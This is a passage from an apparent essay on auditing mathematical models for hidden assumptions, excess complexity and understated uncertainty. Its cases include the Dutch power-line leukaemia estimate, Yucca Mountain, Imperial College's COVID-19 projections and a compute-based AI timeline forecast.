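3. The long-term average strength of the field is what causes the harm.
4. There is a threshold value for the effect.
5. The current in the lines in the year before researchers recorded the disease represents the average current while it was developing.

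The first assumption, that the fields cause the extra cases, was stated openly. The ministry put it in the question, and RIVM repeated it as a condition of the answer. RIVM carried the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the relative risk through the calculation but did not include the uncertainty about causation. If the fields are harmless, the right answer is zero, which lies outside RIVM's range of 0.4 to 0.5. Someone who thought there was a one-in-three chance of a causal link would expect about 0.15 extra cases a year.

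The third assumption, that average field strength was the right measure of exposure, was harder to notice. Researchers used the average because they had data on it, but the harm could come from short peaks, rapid changes or exposure at night. The workshop participants pointed out that a different choice would change both the relative risks and the zones around the lines, so RIVM would have needed an entirely different calculation. In its *advisory report high voltage power lines* (2008), the Health Council also urged extreme caution about using a "dose" when nobody knows which features of the exposure matter and the field is much stronger than those studied.

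EMFs.info's *Number of children affected*, a page on a British website about electric and magnetic fields, shows how much such a choice can matter. It gives two cases a year when the calculation is based on magnetic fields, and five when it is based on a study by the Childhood Cancer Research Group. The second figure is higher because the study found an effect that extends further from power lines than a magnetic effect would, so something else about the areas the lines cross may be responsible.

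Saltelli and colleagues conclude from the Dutch study that the most problematic assumptions lay upstream of RIVM's model, in numbers taken from other disciplines, and that the most influential assumptions also had the weakest support.

The lists compiled by de Jong and colleagues support the first conclusion. They place 28 of the 35 assumptions upstream of RIVM's calculation and seven inside it, so an analyst who examined only RIVM's own steps would have missed four-fifths of the list. Four of the five highest-ranked assumptions are among the 28. The fifth, about average field strength, is inside the calculation, but even it reflects the data available to earlier researchers. However, the ranking doesn't show that an upstream assumption is more likely to be important than one inside the model, because upstream assumptions make up the same proportion of the top five as of the full list.

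The second conclusion is too simple. On a scale from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong), the assumption about average exposure had a median score of 0.5, and the assumption of a causal link had 1.5. But the second-ranked assumption, that power lines are the main reason for differences in exposure, had 3. The participants gave this assumption only 0.5 for plausibility and called it speculative, but it did well on the other criteria, for example because they thought the choice had little to do with the researchers' interests. Someone who looks only at the combined score could therefore conclude that an assumption is sound when the experts consider it doubtful. Very low plausibility scores should count as a warning by themselves.

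The study did not show that the government's precautions were mistaken. Since 2005, the ministry had advised local authorities to avoid, as far as reasonably possible, creating new situations in which children spend long periods where the yearly average field exceeds 0.4 microtesla. This advice relies on the third and fourth assumptions, and the workshop participants called the threshold speculative and practical. But one can defend the policy without claiming that the link is causal. In *Power lines and health part I* (2018), the Health Council found causation unproven but thought the indications strong enough to continue the precautions. Its *Additional argument in support of precautionary policy for overhead power lines* (2022) added indications of more leukaemia among adults living near the lines. RIVM's number is still useful because it suggests that few children would be affected even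 if the fields were the cause.

### The cost of a nuclear accident

In a Belgian exercise with a more drastic outcome, experts and stakeholders examined an attempt to estimate the external costs of a large accident at a Belgian reactor, meaning the costs that would fall on people other than the electricity producer and its customers. The attempt was part of ExternE, a European project on the external costs of energy. Lo Piano and colleagues (2022) report that the participants identified 30 assumptions and calculation steps, selected the six most critical, and judged most of those six questionable. They concluded that the calculation could not produce a plausible estimate of the cost. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the stakeholders largely rejected the model as a tool for policy because they considered its assumptions either implausible or contentious.

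If an assumption is implausible, the analyst should replace it with a better one or admit that none is available. If it is contentious, for instance because people disagree about how to value a lost home in money, the analyst can calculate the cost separately under each view, as Kloprogge and colleagues recommend. Rejecting the whole estimate is reasonable only if the results would be too far apart to help with the decision. Without an estimate, officials comparing energy sources may treat the cost of accidents as zero.

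### The Ecological Footprint

The Ecological Footprint, an indicator published by the Global Footprint Network, compares the area of productive land that people's consumption requires with the area available. It is the basis for Earth Overshoot Day, the date by which humanity has supposedly used up what nature can supply that year. Much of the result depends on carbon dioxide emissions, which the method converts into the area of land needed to absorb them. Lo Piano and colleagues say the Footprint is little more than this comparison between emissions and land, although its publishers present it as a measure of the planet's ecological limits.

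In 2014, Mario Giampietro and Andrea Saltelli criticised the indicator for assuming, among other things, that forests keep absorbing carbon dioxide at the same rate. The rate declines as forests age. A hypothetical country that emits 30 million tonnes a year needs 10 million hectares of forest if each hectare absorbs three tonnes, but 15 million if the forest ages and each hectare absorbs only two. In this example, ignoring the decline makes the footprint too small, so correcting it would make humanity's overuse of nature look worse. An unexamined assumption can weaken the modeller's argument as well as strengthen it.

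They also object that the method counts more productive land as greater natural capacity. If people replace an old forest with a fast-growing plantation, the indicator can improve even though species lose their habitat. Lo Piano and colleagues warn that a government taking the Footprint at face value might therefore adopt ecologically harmful measures.

Researchers at the Global Footprint Network replied in the same journal that the critics had judged the Footprint against a question it was not designed to answer. They said that it compares human demand with what the living world can regenerate, and is not meant to measure every aspect of sustainability. This reasonably answers the objection about plantations, provided that anyone who uses the indicator to choose a policy understands the limitation. It is less convincing about ageing forests, because the rate at which forests absorb carbon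 is part of that comparison. An account of one past year does not have to allow for future ageing if its absorption rate fits the forests standing in that year. The assumption becomes more serious when someone uses the same rate to estimate how much forest would offset emissions for decades to come.

### When the list is long enough, and who ranks it

The main difficulty with assumption hunting is that it has no natural end. The Dutch list includes the assumptions that the address file and the digital map of power lines contain no errors. Someone could go on to ask whether the surveyors' instruments worked. A hostile critic can always find another assumption and call the analysis incomplete.

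A sensible standard would be that a list of assumptions is complete enough if replacing any omitted assumption with a plausible alternative would not change the decision. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns assumptions that nobody has thought of, so an auditor needs indirect evidence. In the 2005 trials, all the participants who filled in an evaluation form felt that they had found the main assumptions, but this is weak evidence because they could not have known what they had overlooked.

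Two groups working separately would provide a better check. Suppose one group finds 30 assumptions and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second group has found 60 per cent of the first group's assumptions. If its 24 are also 60 per cent of all the assumptions, there are about 40 in total. Together the groups have found 36, so there are about four that neither has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. The estimate will be too low if both groups overlook the same things because they have the same training, so the second group should come from a different background.

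The people at the Dutch workshop had fairly similar backgrounds. Three of the six came from KEMA, the engineering firm that had calculated the magnetic fields for RIVM. Another had worked on RIVM's estimates, a fifth had co-written the study, and the sixth came from the Health Council. None of them attended as a resident living near a power line. They had to set aside one assumption, about whether leukaemia is equally common in different countries, because nobody present had the expertise to discuss it. An epidemiologist later explained that it made no difference to the relative risks. That gap was easy to fill because the assumption was already on the list, but an assumption that only an epidemiologist or a resident would have thought of might never have been added.

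The experts also had to guess what absent stakeholders would think. All six gave the middle score for agreement among stakeholders to each of the three highest-ranked assumptions, so this criterion did not distinguish between them. Participants in the 2005 trials had already complained that the criterion was hard to assess, and some suggested inviting stakeholders. For very technical assumptions, Kloprogge and colleagues relay a suggestion that stakeholders choose an expert they trust to represent them.

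The instructions given to a group can change the ranking too. In the 2005 ozone workshop, the facilitator told participants to choose assumptions for their influence on the result, their relevance to policy, or both. Some assumptions ranked high even though participants thought they had relatively little influence. An organiser should ask for separate rankings of influence and policy relevance. How much an assumption affects the result is a factual question, which analysts can sometimes settle by recalculating. Its relevance to policy also depends on what people value, so the people the policy affects should have a say in that ranking.

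Even the factual ranking requires people to agree on what an assumption means. At the power-line workshop, the six experts' scores for the influence of the second-ranked assumption spanned the whole scale. It emerged afterwards that several had taken the assumption to mean only that children near power lines have a higher total exposure than children further away.

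## Hubris: when a larger model knows less

When a model leaves something out, modellers can add it. The epidemic model in the first section could include disability, for example. Each addition removes an assumption but brings in new inputs to estimate. Under the heading "Mind the hubris", the manifesto warns that this can make predictions worse.

Saltelli and colleagues argue that as modellers include more phenomena, a model may fit the data used to set its parameters more closely, but its predictions typically become less accurate. They add that uncertainty builds up with each new parameter, and the error could grow until the predictions are useless. They want modellers to look for the best balance between complexity and error. In one of their examples, a simple HIV model that focused on promiscuity proved more reliable than a more involved one based on how often people had sex.

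These claims describe two problems. The first is overfitting, in which a model with many adjustable parameters fits chance patterns in the data that will not recur. Modellers can guard against it by testing the model on held-back data or by using a statistical criterion that penalises every extra parameter. The second can affect a model that has never been fitted to data, in which case those safeguards are unavailable.

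### The uncertainty cascade and O'Neill's conjecture

Puy and Saltelli (2022), in *Mind the hubris*, give the example of a model of aquifer pollution. Modellers might extend it to show how the pollution reaches the surface, how crops process it, and how it affects people's health. Each stage takes the previous stage's uncertain output and adds more uncertain inputs. This growth in uncertainty is called the uncertainty cascade.

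Suppose that each of four stages multiplies the result by a factor that could be anywhere from half to double its best estimate. After one stage, the highest possible result is four times the lowest. After four, it is 256 times the lowest. Those extremes occur only if all the errors are in the same direction, and independent errors partly cancel. If each stage is typically off by a factor of two, the result after four stages is typically off by a factor of about four.

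Leaving stages out also causes errors. According to O'Neill's conjecture, which Saltelli described in 2017, a model that is too simple misses important features of the system, while one that is too complex accumulates errors from its estimated parameters. Machine learning researchers call a similar problem the bias-variance trade-off. The invented numbers below show how total error might change as a modeller adds processes.

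| Processes included | Error from omissions | Error from estimated inputs | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 3 | 35 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 15 | 17 |

The best model here has four processes. If better measurements cut the error each process adds from 3 to 1, the total error keeps falling and reaches 7 at five processes. The best size therefore depends on how well people can measure the inputs.

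A modeller with no observations to compare against can estimate only the third column, by running the model over the ranges of its inputs. The error from omissions stays unknown, so if the spread of results widens after an addition to the model, the modeller can't tell whether the total error has risen or fallen.

### Size and effective dimension

The number of inputs is a poor guide to how uncertain a model's output will be. Lo Piano and colleagues cite a study of a large hydrological model developed by Environment and Climate Change Canada. Of its 100 input factors, 4 caused most of the variation in the output. The other 96 may still be useful, because an input that barely affects a river's yearly flow might matter a great deal for a spring flood.

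Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, propose a better guide, called effective dimension. They measure it in two ways, using the sensitivity indices described earlier:

- **The number of influential inputs.** An input counts if its total-order index is above 0.05.
- **The highest order of interaction that matters.** This is the smallest number *n* for which effects involving up to *n* inputs at a time explain at least 99 per cent of the variance. Puy and colleagues say that this cut-off is arbitrary.

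In the two-by-two timelines example, both inputs are influential by this definition. Their separate effects explained only 93 per cent of the variance, so the second measure is also two. A model that only added up its inputs would score one on the second measure, even if it had 100 of them.

The second measure matters because interactions can greatly increase the spread of a model's output. For example, a model might have ten independent inputs, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. The standard deviation of a single input is 58 per cent of its mean. If the model adds the inputs together, the standard deviation of its output is only 18 per cent of the mean, because high and low values partly cancel. If it multiplies the same ten inputs, the standard deviation is about four times the mean.

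Puy and colleagues first tested the idea on a standard mathematical function that multiplies its inputs, randomly varying how much each one counted. They weighted the draw towards functions with interactions, so this test shows the effect of interactions, not how common they are. They then generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 types of response curve. The spread of the outputs, relative to the mean, tended to grow as they added inputs and higher-order interactions together. It also grew when they kept the number of inputs at 15 and added only interactions, whereas extra inputs without higher-order interactions did not necessarily widen it.

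Puy and colleagues also examined models that scientists had built for practical purposes. One calculates how much water farmers withdraw to irrigate wheat, which requires an estimate of evapotranspiration, the water that passes from soil and plants into the air. About 50 equations exist for estimating this for a reference crop, and the results of two of the most widely used can differ by a factor of two or more. When the researchers let the choice of equation vary, the number of influential inputs rose only from five to six, but the output became much more uncertain than with either equation alone.

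This result shows a limit of the whole study, whose tests measure how widely a model's results spread, not how far they are from the truth. Using a single evapotranspiration equation narrows the range only by ignoring the disagreement about which equation is best, so the wider range is the better answer. The study supports the manifesto's claim that uncertainty builds up, but it does not establish that more detailed models typically predict less accurately.

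Puy and colleagues accept part of this point. They prefer the motto "model responsibly" to "simple is beautiful", and object mainly to detail whose uncertainty nobody has examined. They also observe that in most models a few inputs cause most of the effects. If so, much of the detail that modellers add will hardly change the output and will mainly make the model harder to run and check.

### The cost of checking a large model

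Puy and Saltelli use a grid to show how adding inputs to a model increases the number of sample points needed. Ten evenly spaced points are enough to sample one input, but the same spacing requires 1,000 points for three inputs and ten billion for ten. The number of possible interactions also rises, from 4 among three inputs to 26 among five and, by their formula, 1,013 among ten.

The grid exaggerates the difficulty, because a Monte Carlo analysis doesn't need one. How precisely 10,000 random runs estimate the mean depends on how widely the output varies, not directly on the number of inputs. Finding which inputs cause the variation takes more runs. For each point in the base sample, the method that Puy and colleagues used needs two runs per input, plus two more. With 100 inputs and a base sample of 1,000, that makes 202,000 runs. On one machine, these would take a little over two days if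 each run takes a second, and more than 550 years if each takes a day. Modellers can shorten this by using many machines, or by first screening out unimportant inputs with a method that needs fewer runs.

A large model also has more room for programming errors. The Imperial College COVID-19 model had about 900 parameters and 15,000 lines of code. Puy and Saltelli quote an estimate of 1 to 25 errors per 1,000 lines in commercial software, which would mean 15 to 375 errors in a program of that length, though many might not affect the results.

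New modules also bring in new assumptions. After the 2015 Paris agreement, modellers added modules to combined climate and economic models that allowed the simulated world to limit warming to 1.5°C. These modules assumed very wide use of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which were still at an early stage of development. Puy and Saltelli suggest that such models may now contain too many questionable assumptions for peer reviewers to examine.

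Puy and Saltelli also argue that institutions become attached to large models because setting one up and training people to use it is expensive. In about 1,000 papers that used 13 global models of water, vegetation and land, the first author's institution predicted the choice of model about 75 per cent of the time. This shows a strong habit, but not necessarily a bad one, since researchers may get better results from a model they know well. Puy and Saltelli did not compare large models with small ones, so the figure does not show that size causes the attachment.

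### Yucca Mountain

The manifesto's extreme example of complexity is the total system performance assessment, a model the US Department of Energy used to evaluate the risks of a proposed repository for radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The model had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, and regulators wanted it to predict a million years of safety. But the time water needs to percolate down to the repository was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. In the manifesto's view, this uncertainty made the model's size irrelevant.

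In 2012, Saltelli and colleagues had given a different figure. They reported that the modellers assumed a percolation rate of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found chlorine-36 at the depth of the repository. Nuclear weapons tests had released this radioactive form of chlorine into the atmosphere, so its presence suggested that rainwater had travelled down within about 50 years. Saltelli and colleagues wrote that this evidence raised the estimated rate by four orders of magnitude, to around three metres a year.

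Three metres is 3,000 times the top of the assumed range and 150,000 times the bottom. That is an increase of about three and a half to five orders of magnitude, so "four" is a reasonable summary. The manifesto's "three" refers to the uncertainty in a travel time, a different quantity, so the two figures need not agree.

Comparing millimetres with metres may also be misleading. A percolation rate in millimetres a year normally means the water that passes through each square metre of rock, averaged over a wide area, while the chlorine-36 indicates how fast the quickest water moved. If an average of 1 millimetre a year flows entirely through cracks that make up a thousandth of the rock, the water in the cracks descends a metre a year. So a fast route through the rock would not by itself show that the average was wrong.

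Neither account mentions that the chlorine-36 evidence is disputed. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006) traces the dispute to the late 1990s, when Los Alamos National Laboratory analysed 288 samples from the walls of a tunnel in the mountain. In 37 of them, the proportion of chlorine-36 in the chlorine was high enough to suggest that small amounts of water from the period of the bomb tests had reached depths of 200 to 300 metres.

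The Survey then drilled new holes near a fault where Los Alamos had found many high values, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysed the chlorine. None of the 34 samples reached the level that indicates bomb-test water. When both laboratories analysed rock from a side tunnel near the same fault, Los Alamos again found high values and Livermore did not. However, measurements of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, indicated that some water in faulted areas had entered the mountain after 1952. The Survey recommended checks for contamination and another independent study.

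*Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* (Cizdziel, 2006) describes such a study by the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. Only one of the rock samples with reliable results was above the bomb-test threshold, and the team had no time to repeat the measurement. Cizdziel concluded that the data were too few to settle the matter. The team could not recheck some of the older samples because the trailer that held them had been infested by rodents and sprayed with chlorine bleach. A journal paper, *Recent measurements of 36Cl in Yucca Mountain rock, soil and seepage*, likewise reports a high value at one fault and none at four other sites.

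An auditor should therefore not present the error of three or four orders of magnitude as established. The weaker criticism still holds, because after years of work on a model with hundreds of parts, experts could not agree whether chlorine-36 from the bomb tests had reached the repository level, and adding another sub-model would not have settled the question.

Yucca Mountain is not a clear case of too much detail either. In the 2012 account, the error came from treating the rock as uniform, when a model with cracks and faults would have been more realistic. (The account calls the rock granite, but it is tuff, which forms from volcanic ash.) In O'Neill's terms, this is an error of omission, the kind found in simple models, but it can also occur in a very large model that oversimplifies the part that matters most.

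Puy and colleagues show how modellers might find that part, using a much smaller waste model with ten uncertain inputs. The model follows a leak from the waste into a surrounding buffer, through the rock, and to people who drink contaminated water. The number of influential inputs rises along the way from one to two, then five, then six, and the uncertainty grows most when the leak passes from the buffer into the rock.

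They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which modellers can predict more reliably, rather than the dose that reaches people. But to protect people, a regulator still has to decide how much leakage is safe, and that depends on what happens in the rock. The proposal moves the uncertainty from the test the repository must pass to the choice of the limit. This might still be an improvement, because the regulator can set a cautious limit openly instead of relying on an uncertain prediction of the dose.

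### Irrigation

Research on irrigation offers a clearer case of excess detail. Global hydrological models simulate the movement of water, including the water farmers take for their crops. Lo Piano and colleagues report that a linear regression, a straight-line formula fitted to data, closely approximates the models' figures for irrigation water using only one variable, the area of irrigated land.

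The irrigated area is itself hard to predict. The manifesto cites an analysis by Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli of how much land people will irrigate in future. They varied population growth, the spread of irrigation and the mathematical relationship between the two, and the estimates differed more than fivefold. If water use is roughly proportional to area, estimates of water use will differ at least as much, even if the rest of the hydrological model is perfect. Research on what determines the irrigated area is therefore likely to be more useful for estimating the global total in 2050 than a finer simulation of soil and plants.

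The regression approximates the large models' results, so it will share any errors in them. It can't replace the models for other purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a particular river will run low in August needs a description of that river, its rainfall and the people who use its water.

### When detail is worth having

Weather forecasting shows that a large, complicated model can deserve trust. Forecasters constantly check their forecasts against the actual weather, so they can observe the total error. If they add a process to the model, they can compare forecasts with and without it, and remove it if it doesn't help. People also get practice using the forecasts, and as the manifesto points out, picnickers, airline executives and fishers know that a forecast is uncertain and how to allow for that in their decisions.

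Some questions can't be answered without a detailed model. Puy and colleagues compared three versions of an epidemic model, which differed in how they represented vaccination. The version without vaccination generally gave the least uncertain results, and a version with a simple form of it was only slightly more uncertain. The most detailed version, which distinguished between vaccination strategies, was the most uncertain, especially later in the epidemic. Puy and colleagues would use the simplest version to follow the number of infections, and the middle one to study the effects of vaccination. A government choosing between giving people one dose or two can't use the simplest model, however precise its results are. If the detailed model gives too wide a range to favour either policy, the government still learns that the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

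A detailed model can also reveal behaviour that nobody expected, if its users explore the full range of inputs. The manifesto itself mentions the discovery that some people and events spread COVID-19 far more than others. A model that gives every infected person the same chance of infecting others cannot represent this variation, however its few parameters are adjusted.

### A compute-based AI forecast

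Some forecasters use the growth in computing power to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is an influential example. *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that it inspired many of the modelling choices behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, adds that some of the key parameters in Davidson's model seem to have been far off. By his account, correcting them moves the median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, from around 2040 to around 2030.

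The forecaster who made the remark doesn't identify the parameters or show the calculation, and their own team had expected rapid progress, so an auditor should repeat the correction before relying on it. But a few parameters could plausibly move the date by ten years, as a much simpler calculation shows.

As an invented example, suppose that transformative AI needs 4 to 12 orders of magnitude more computing power than today's systems, and that available computing power grows fourfold each year. Each order of magnitude then takes about 1.7 years, so the wait is between 7 and 20 years. An error of six orders of magnitude in the requirement would move the date by ten years.

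A modeller might add a module in which early AI products attract more investment, so that computing power grows fivefold each year instead. The wait then falls to between 6 and 17 years. The new module shortens the wait by one to three years, but uncertainty about the requirement still changes it by more than eleven. Experts can disagree about requirements by amounts like these. Kokotajlo mentions a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who estimated that running transformative AI would take 8 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Kokotajlo thought the estimate was far off.

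Forecasters can check the assumed growth in computing power against new figures every year, but they can't observe how much computing power transformative AI requires until somebody builds it. Until then, each new system that falls short rules out only some of the lowest estimates. A forecaster would therefore help readers more by giving a separate date for each plausible requirement than by refining the investment module.

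## Uncertainty made too small or too large

A forecaster who gives a separate date for each plausible computing requirement still has to decide which requirements are plausible, and may be tempted to leave out the extreme ones to make the forecast look more useful. Rule 3, on detecting garbage in, garbage out, addresses this temptation. Programmers use the phrase when bad data produce bad results. For the rule, Saltelli and colleagues adopted the narrower meaning that Funtowicz and Ravetz gave it in 1990: science "where uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate".

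Suppose a bridge would bring benefits of £50 million to £250 million and cost £80 million to £200 million. The net result is anywhere from a loss of £150 million to a gain of £170 million, which gives a transport ministry little help in deciding whether to build it. If the analyst narrows the benefits to £140–160 million and the cost to £100–120 million, the net result becomes a gain of £20 million to £60 million. Every number in the second version is plausible, but the analyst has misled the ministry by leaving out other plausible values.

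A modeller can also report one kind of uncertainty and omit the rest. Lo Piano and colleagues object that the organisers of PISA publish only the standard error of each country's score, which measures the chance variation from testing a sample of pupils. In past rounds, some countries exceeded the limit set by the test's designers by leaving out more than 5 per cent of the pupils who could have taken part, such as recent immigrants and those with special educational needs. The standard error does not include the effect of leaving these pupils out.

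### Error, false precision and ignorance

An honest mistake can do as much harm as a trimmed range, but it is a different problem. The Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff concluded that public debt above 90 per cent of a country's yearly output was unsafe. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst later found a coding error in Reinhart and Rogoff's work. Saltelli and Funtowicz note in Issues in Science and Technology that the correction came too late to undo much of the damage to the debate about austerity. Nobody made this error to keep the answer usable, and wider input ranges would not have exposed it.

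False precision means giving a number in more detail than the evidence supports. Saltelli and Funtowicz illustrate it with a museum guard who tells visitors that a fossil is 60 million and 9 years old, because it was 60 million years old when he started work nine years ago. They also cite the Stern Review, which stated that by 2100 climate change could cause an additional 165,000 to 250,000 child deaths a year in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. That is a margin of about 20 per cent either way for a quantity that depends on a century of politics, medicine and economic growth. Because false precision is easy to spot, Saltelli and Funtowicz treat it as a common sign that a modeller has hidden uncertainty, though it can also come from carelessly copying too many digits from a computer.

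Sometimes a modeller cannot honestly give any range, because nobody knows enough to list the possibilities. Even a modeller who gives a very wide range claims to know that the truth lies inside it. In the manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues praise the US government epidemiologist Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that "there is no number-answer to your question".

### Imperial College's 510,000 deaths

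Imperial College published its estimate in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) on 16 March 2020. The program behind it, later known as CovidSim, simulated individuals meeting at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. If nobody took any precautions, the model predicted that 81 per cent of the population of Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely because people would change their behaviour even without government orders. The death estimate excluded any extra deaths caused by overwhelmed hospitals.

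The range of 410,000 to 550,000 deaths comes from varying the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. They used 2.4 for their main estimate and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. But they were at least as uncertain about the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. They put it at 0.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent, and did not vary it when calculating the range of deaths.

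We can estimate roughly what would have happened if they had, because deaths are proportional to the fatality ratio for a given number of infections. The middle row below shows their results, and the other two rows show those results scaled up or down.

| Infection fatality ratio | R0 of 2.0 | R0 of 2.4 | R0 of 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 180,000 | 230,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.9% | 410,000 | 510,000 | 550,000 |
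| 1.4% | 640,000 | 790,000 | 860,000 |

With only two inputs varied, the highest figure is almost five times the lowest. In the published range, it is about a third higher.

The manifesto is therefore right that the published range for the death toll was far too narrow. But Ferguson and colleagues tested their ranking of policies more thoroughly, and found that varying the fatality ratio from 0.25 to 1.0 per cent made little difference to it. Their warning that hospitals could not cope was also much more reliable than the figure of 510,000 deaths. They found that even the most effective policy short of suppressing the epidemic would require at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as Britain could provide. If the true fatality ratio were 0.4 per cent and the need for beds fell in proportion, Britain would still need more than three times as many as it could provide.

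There is also no evidence that the team narrowed the range to keep the answer usable. They wrote that there were "very large uncertainties" about transmission, the effect of policies and how people would behave. But these warnings were in the text, and people repeated the number without them.

Nguyen (2024) proposes a remedy borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Advisers would attach a statement of confidence to each projection and use their own judgement to translate a model's output into a claim about the real world. Nguyen's slogan is "tell me what you think (and why), not (just) what your models say". In March 2020, an adviser might have expressed high confidence that an epidemic without precautions would kill hundreds of thousands of people, and low confidence in any particular number. This makes the advice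 more openly subjective, but Nguyen rejects that objection because the choice of inputs was already subjective.

### Six thousand runs of CovidSim

The Royal Society later commissioned a team led by Peter Coveney, a chemist and computer scientist at University College London, to examine the program. According to Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020), the team ran it 6,000 times on a supercomputer with different inputs. With advice from Imperial, they selected 60 of the program's 940 parameters to explore and then concentrated on the 19 that mattered most. Three of these accounted for up to two-thirds of the variation in deaths:

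- the latent period, during which an infected person can't yet pass on the virus
- the effectiveness of social distancing
- the delay before people with the disease isolate themselves

Coveney's team studied scenarios in which the government imposes a lockdown, and did not examine the 510,000 figure. In one scenario, the lockdown begins once 60 new patients a week need intensive care, and Ferguson and colleagues had predicted 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged around 15,000 deaths, and some gave more than 40,000. In this case, a single run had made the danger look smaller, whereas critics of lockdown usually accused the Imperial team of exaggerating it.

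The average is higher than the single prediction because infections grow exponentially until the lockdown takes effect. Suppose deaths double for every four days of delay and the best guess is 10,000 deaths. If the lockdown takes effect eight days earlier than expected, there are 2,500 deaths. If it takes effect eight days later, there are 40,000. The average of the three is 17,500, even though the best guess for the timing is in the middle. A modeller who runs the program once, with the best guess for every input, will miss this.

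Coveney's team reported that the model amplified the uncertainty in its inputs by 300 per cent. The standard deviation averaged about 20 per cent of the mean for the inputs and was about 61 per cent of the mean for the predicted deaths, roughly three times as large. In a second scenario with a later lockdown, the uncertainty only doubled. These results depend on the input ranges, some of which the team chose without firm evidence. They acknowledged that one range of plus or minus 20 per cent could just as well have been 15 per cent.

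Even 6,000 runs did not capture the epidemic's actual course well. Britain locked down about a week later than the simulations assumed, and the virus had already spread further than the modellers thought in March. Varying the parameters could not correct for this, because the starting conditions and the lockdown rules stayed fixed within each scenario.

In *Coronavirus*, a Science Museum Group blog post, Highfield reports replies from Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team. Ferguson said that up to 800 of the parameters describe things such as the population, household sizes and hospital demand, and that the core of the model has only six or seven. He was not surprised by a lopsided spread of results, because a lockdown interrupts exponential growth. He agreed that the epidemic had been more advanced than his team believed, but said that the model reproduces its course fairly well if given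 suitable timings. On the general point about complexity, Coveney replied that with so many parameters and hindsight, one can make such a model fit almost any curve.

Ferguson also told Nature that he accepted most of the case for running many simulations, but that "we just weren't in a position to do that in March". His team has since adopted methods that represent uncertain inputs as probability distributions. It used a simpler model for the decision on England's second lockdown because it could run that model several times a week.

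His explanation is reasonable for 6,000 runs on a supercomputer, but multiplying the death toll by the limits of the fatality ratio takes a few minutes. Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) had already given a much wider range. In *The effect of social distance measures on deaths and peak demand*, they wrote on 3 March that an epidemic without precautions would cause 570,000 deaths in England, with a range of 150,000 to 1,200,000. They used agreed worst-case values for the severity of the disease, and a note added later warns against reading the figure as a forecast, so it is not a rival best guess. But officials did receive an estimate with an eightfold range almost two weeks before Imperial published its report. The epidemiologist Rowland Kao pointed out to Nature that the government compared several models.

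### The WHO's 190,000 deaths in Africa

The manifesto's other example of false precision in the pandemic is a World Health Organization prediction of up to 190,000 deaths in Africa. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the modellers obtained this figure by raising ten uncertain probabilities by 10 per cent each, with no theoretical or empirical reason for choosing 10 per cent or for treating all ten as equally uncertain.

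The effect of raising all ten probabilities by 10 per cent depends on how the model combines them. If it multiplied them together, the result would rise by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, but if it averaged them, the result would rise by only 10 per cent. The result would not be an upper limit in either case, because a probability that researchers know only to within a factor of two could be much more than 10 per cent too low. "Up to 190,000" is the result of a thought experiment, though the wording suggests an upper limit. Saltelli and colleagues say that such thought experiments are useful as long as nobody treats them as predictions.

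A global analysis with a separate range for each probability would have been better. If the evidence was too weak for that, the WHO could still have published the scenario and stated the arbitrary 10 per cent next to the death toll.

### Mortgage ratings and the years before the crash

The inputs to a model can also seem more certain than they are because the data come from a short, favourable period. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks combined mortgages, sometimes as many as two thousand, into securities called collateralised debt obligations. To price them, analysts used a formula by David X. Li in which a correlation coefficient describes how likely borrowers are to default together. Saltelli and colleagues explain that the analysts estimated this coefficient from a short history in which house prices were rising. In those years, few borrowers defaulted at the same time, so the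 model gave a very low probability that they would.

As an invented example, suppose that 2 per cent of borrowers default in a normal year and 20 per cent in a housing slump, that slumps come one year in ten, and that defaults within any given year are independent. An analyst with data only from normal years would estimate the chance that two particular borrowers both default in a year at 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 per cent. The true chance, averaged over all years, is 0.44 per cent, about eleven times higher. For one particular borrower, the true chance of default is only about twice the analyst's estimate. The analyst's error is therefore much larger for joint defaults, which are what make a bundle of mortgages unsafe.

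Adding more mortgages from the same good years would narrow the statistical interval around the estimate without correcting the estimate itself. An auditor should therefore ask what kinds of years are missing from the data and recalculate the result as if one of them had occurred.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz thought the error was partly deliberate. Saltelli and Funtowicz, in their article for Issues in Science and Technology, quote his view that part of the purpose of the models was to give as much as possible of a poor mortgage the top credit rating, AAA. If he was right, the case fits Funtowicz and Ravetz's definition exactly. But an analyst who simply used all the available data could have made the same mistake, and the check for a missing slump would have exposed it either way.

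### When doubt is the product

People who want to prevent a decision have an incentive to exaggerate uncertainty, because doubt about the evidence makes it easier to argue for waiting. Lo Piano and colleagues include this in rule 3, with the example of an opponent who exaggerates uncertainty to defeat a regulator's assessment.

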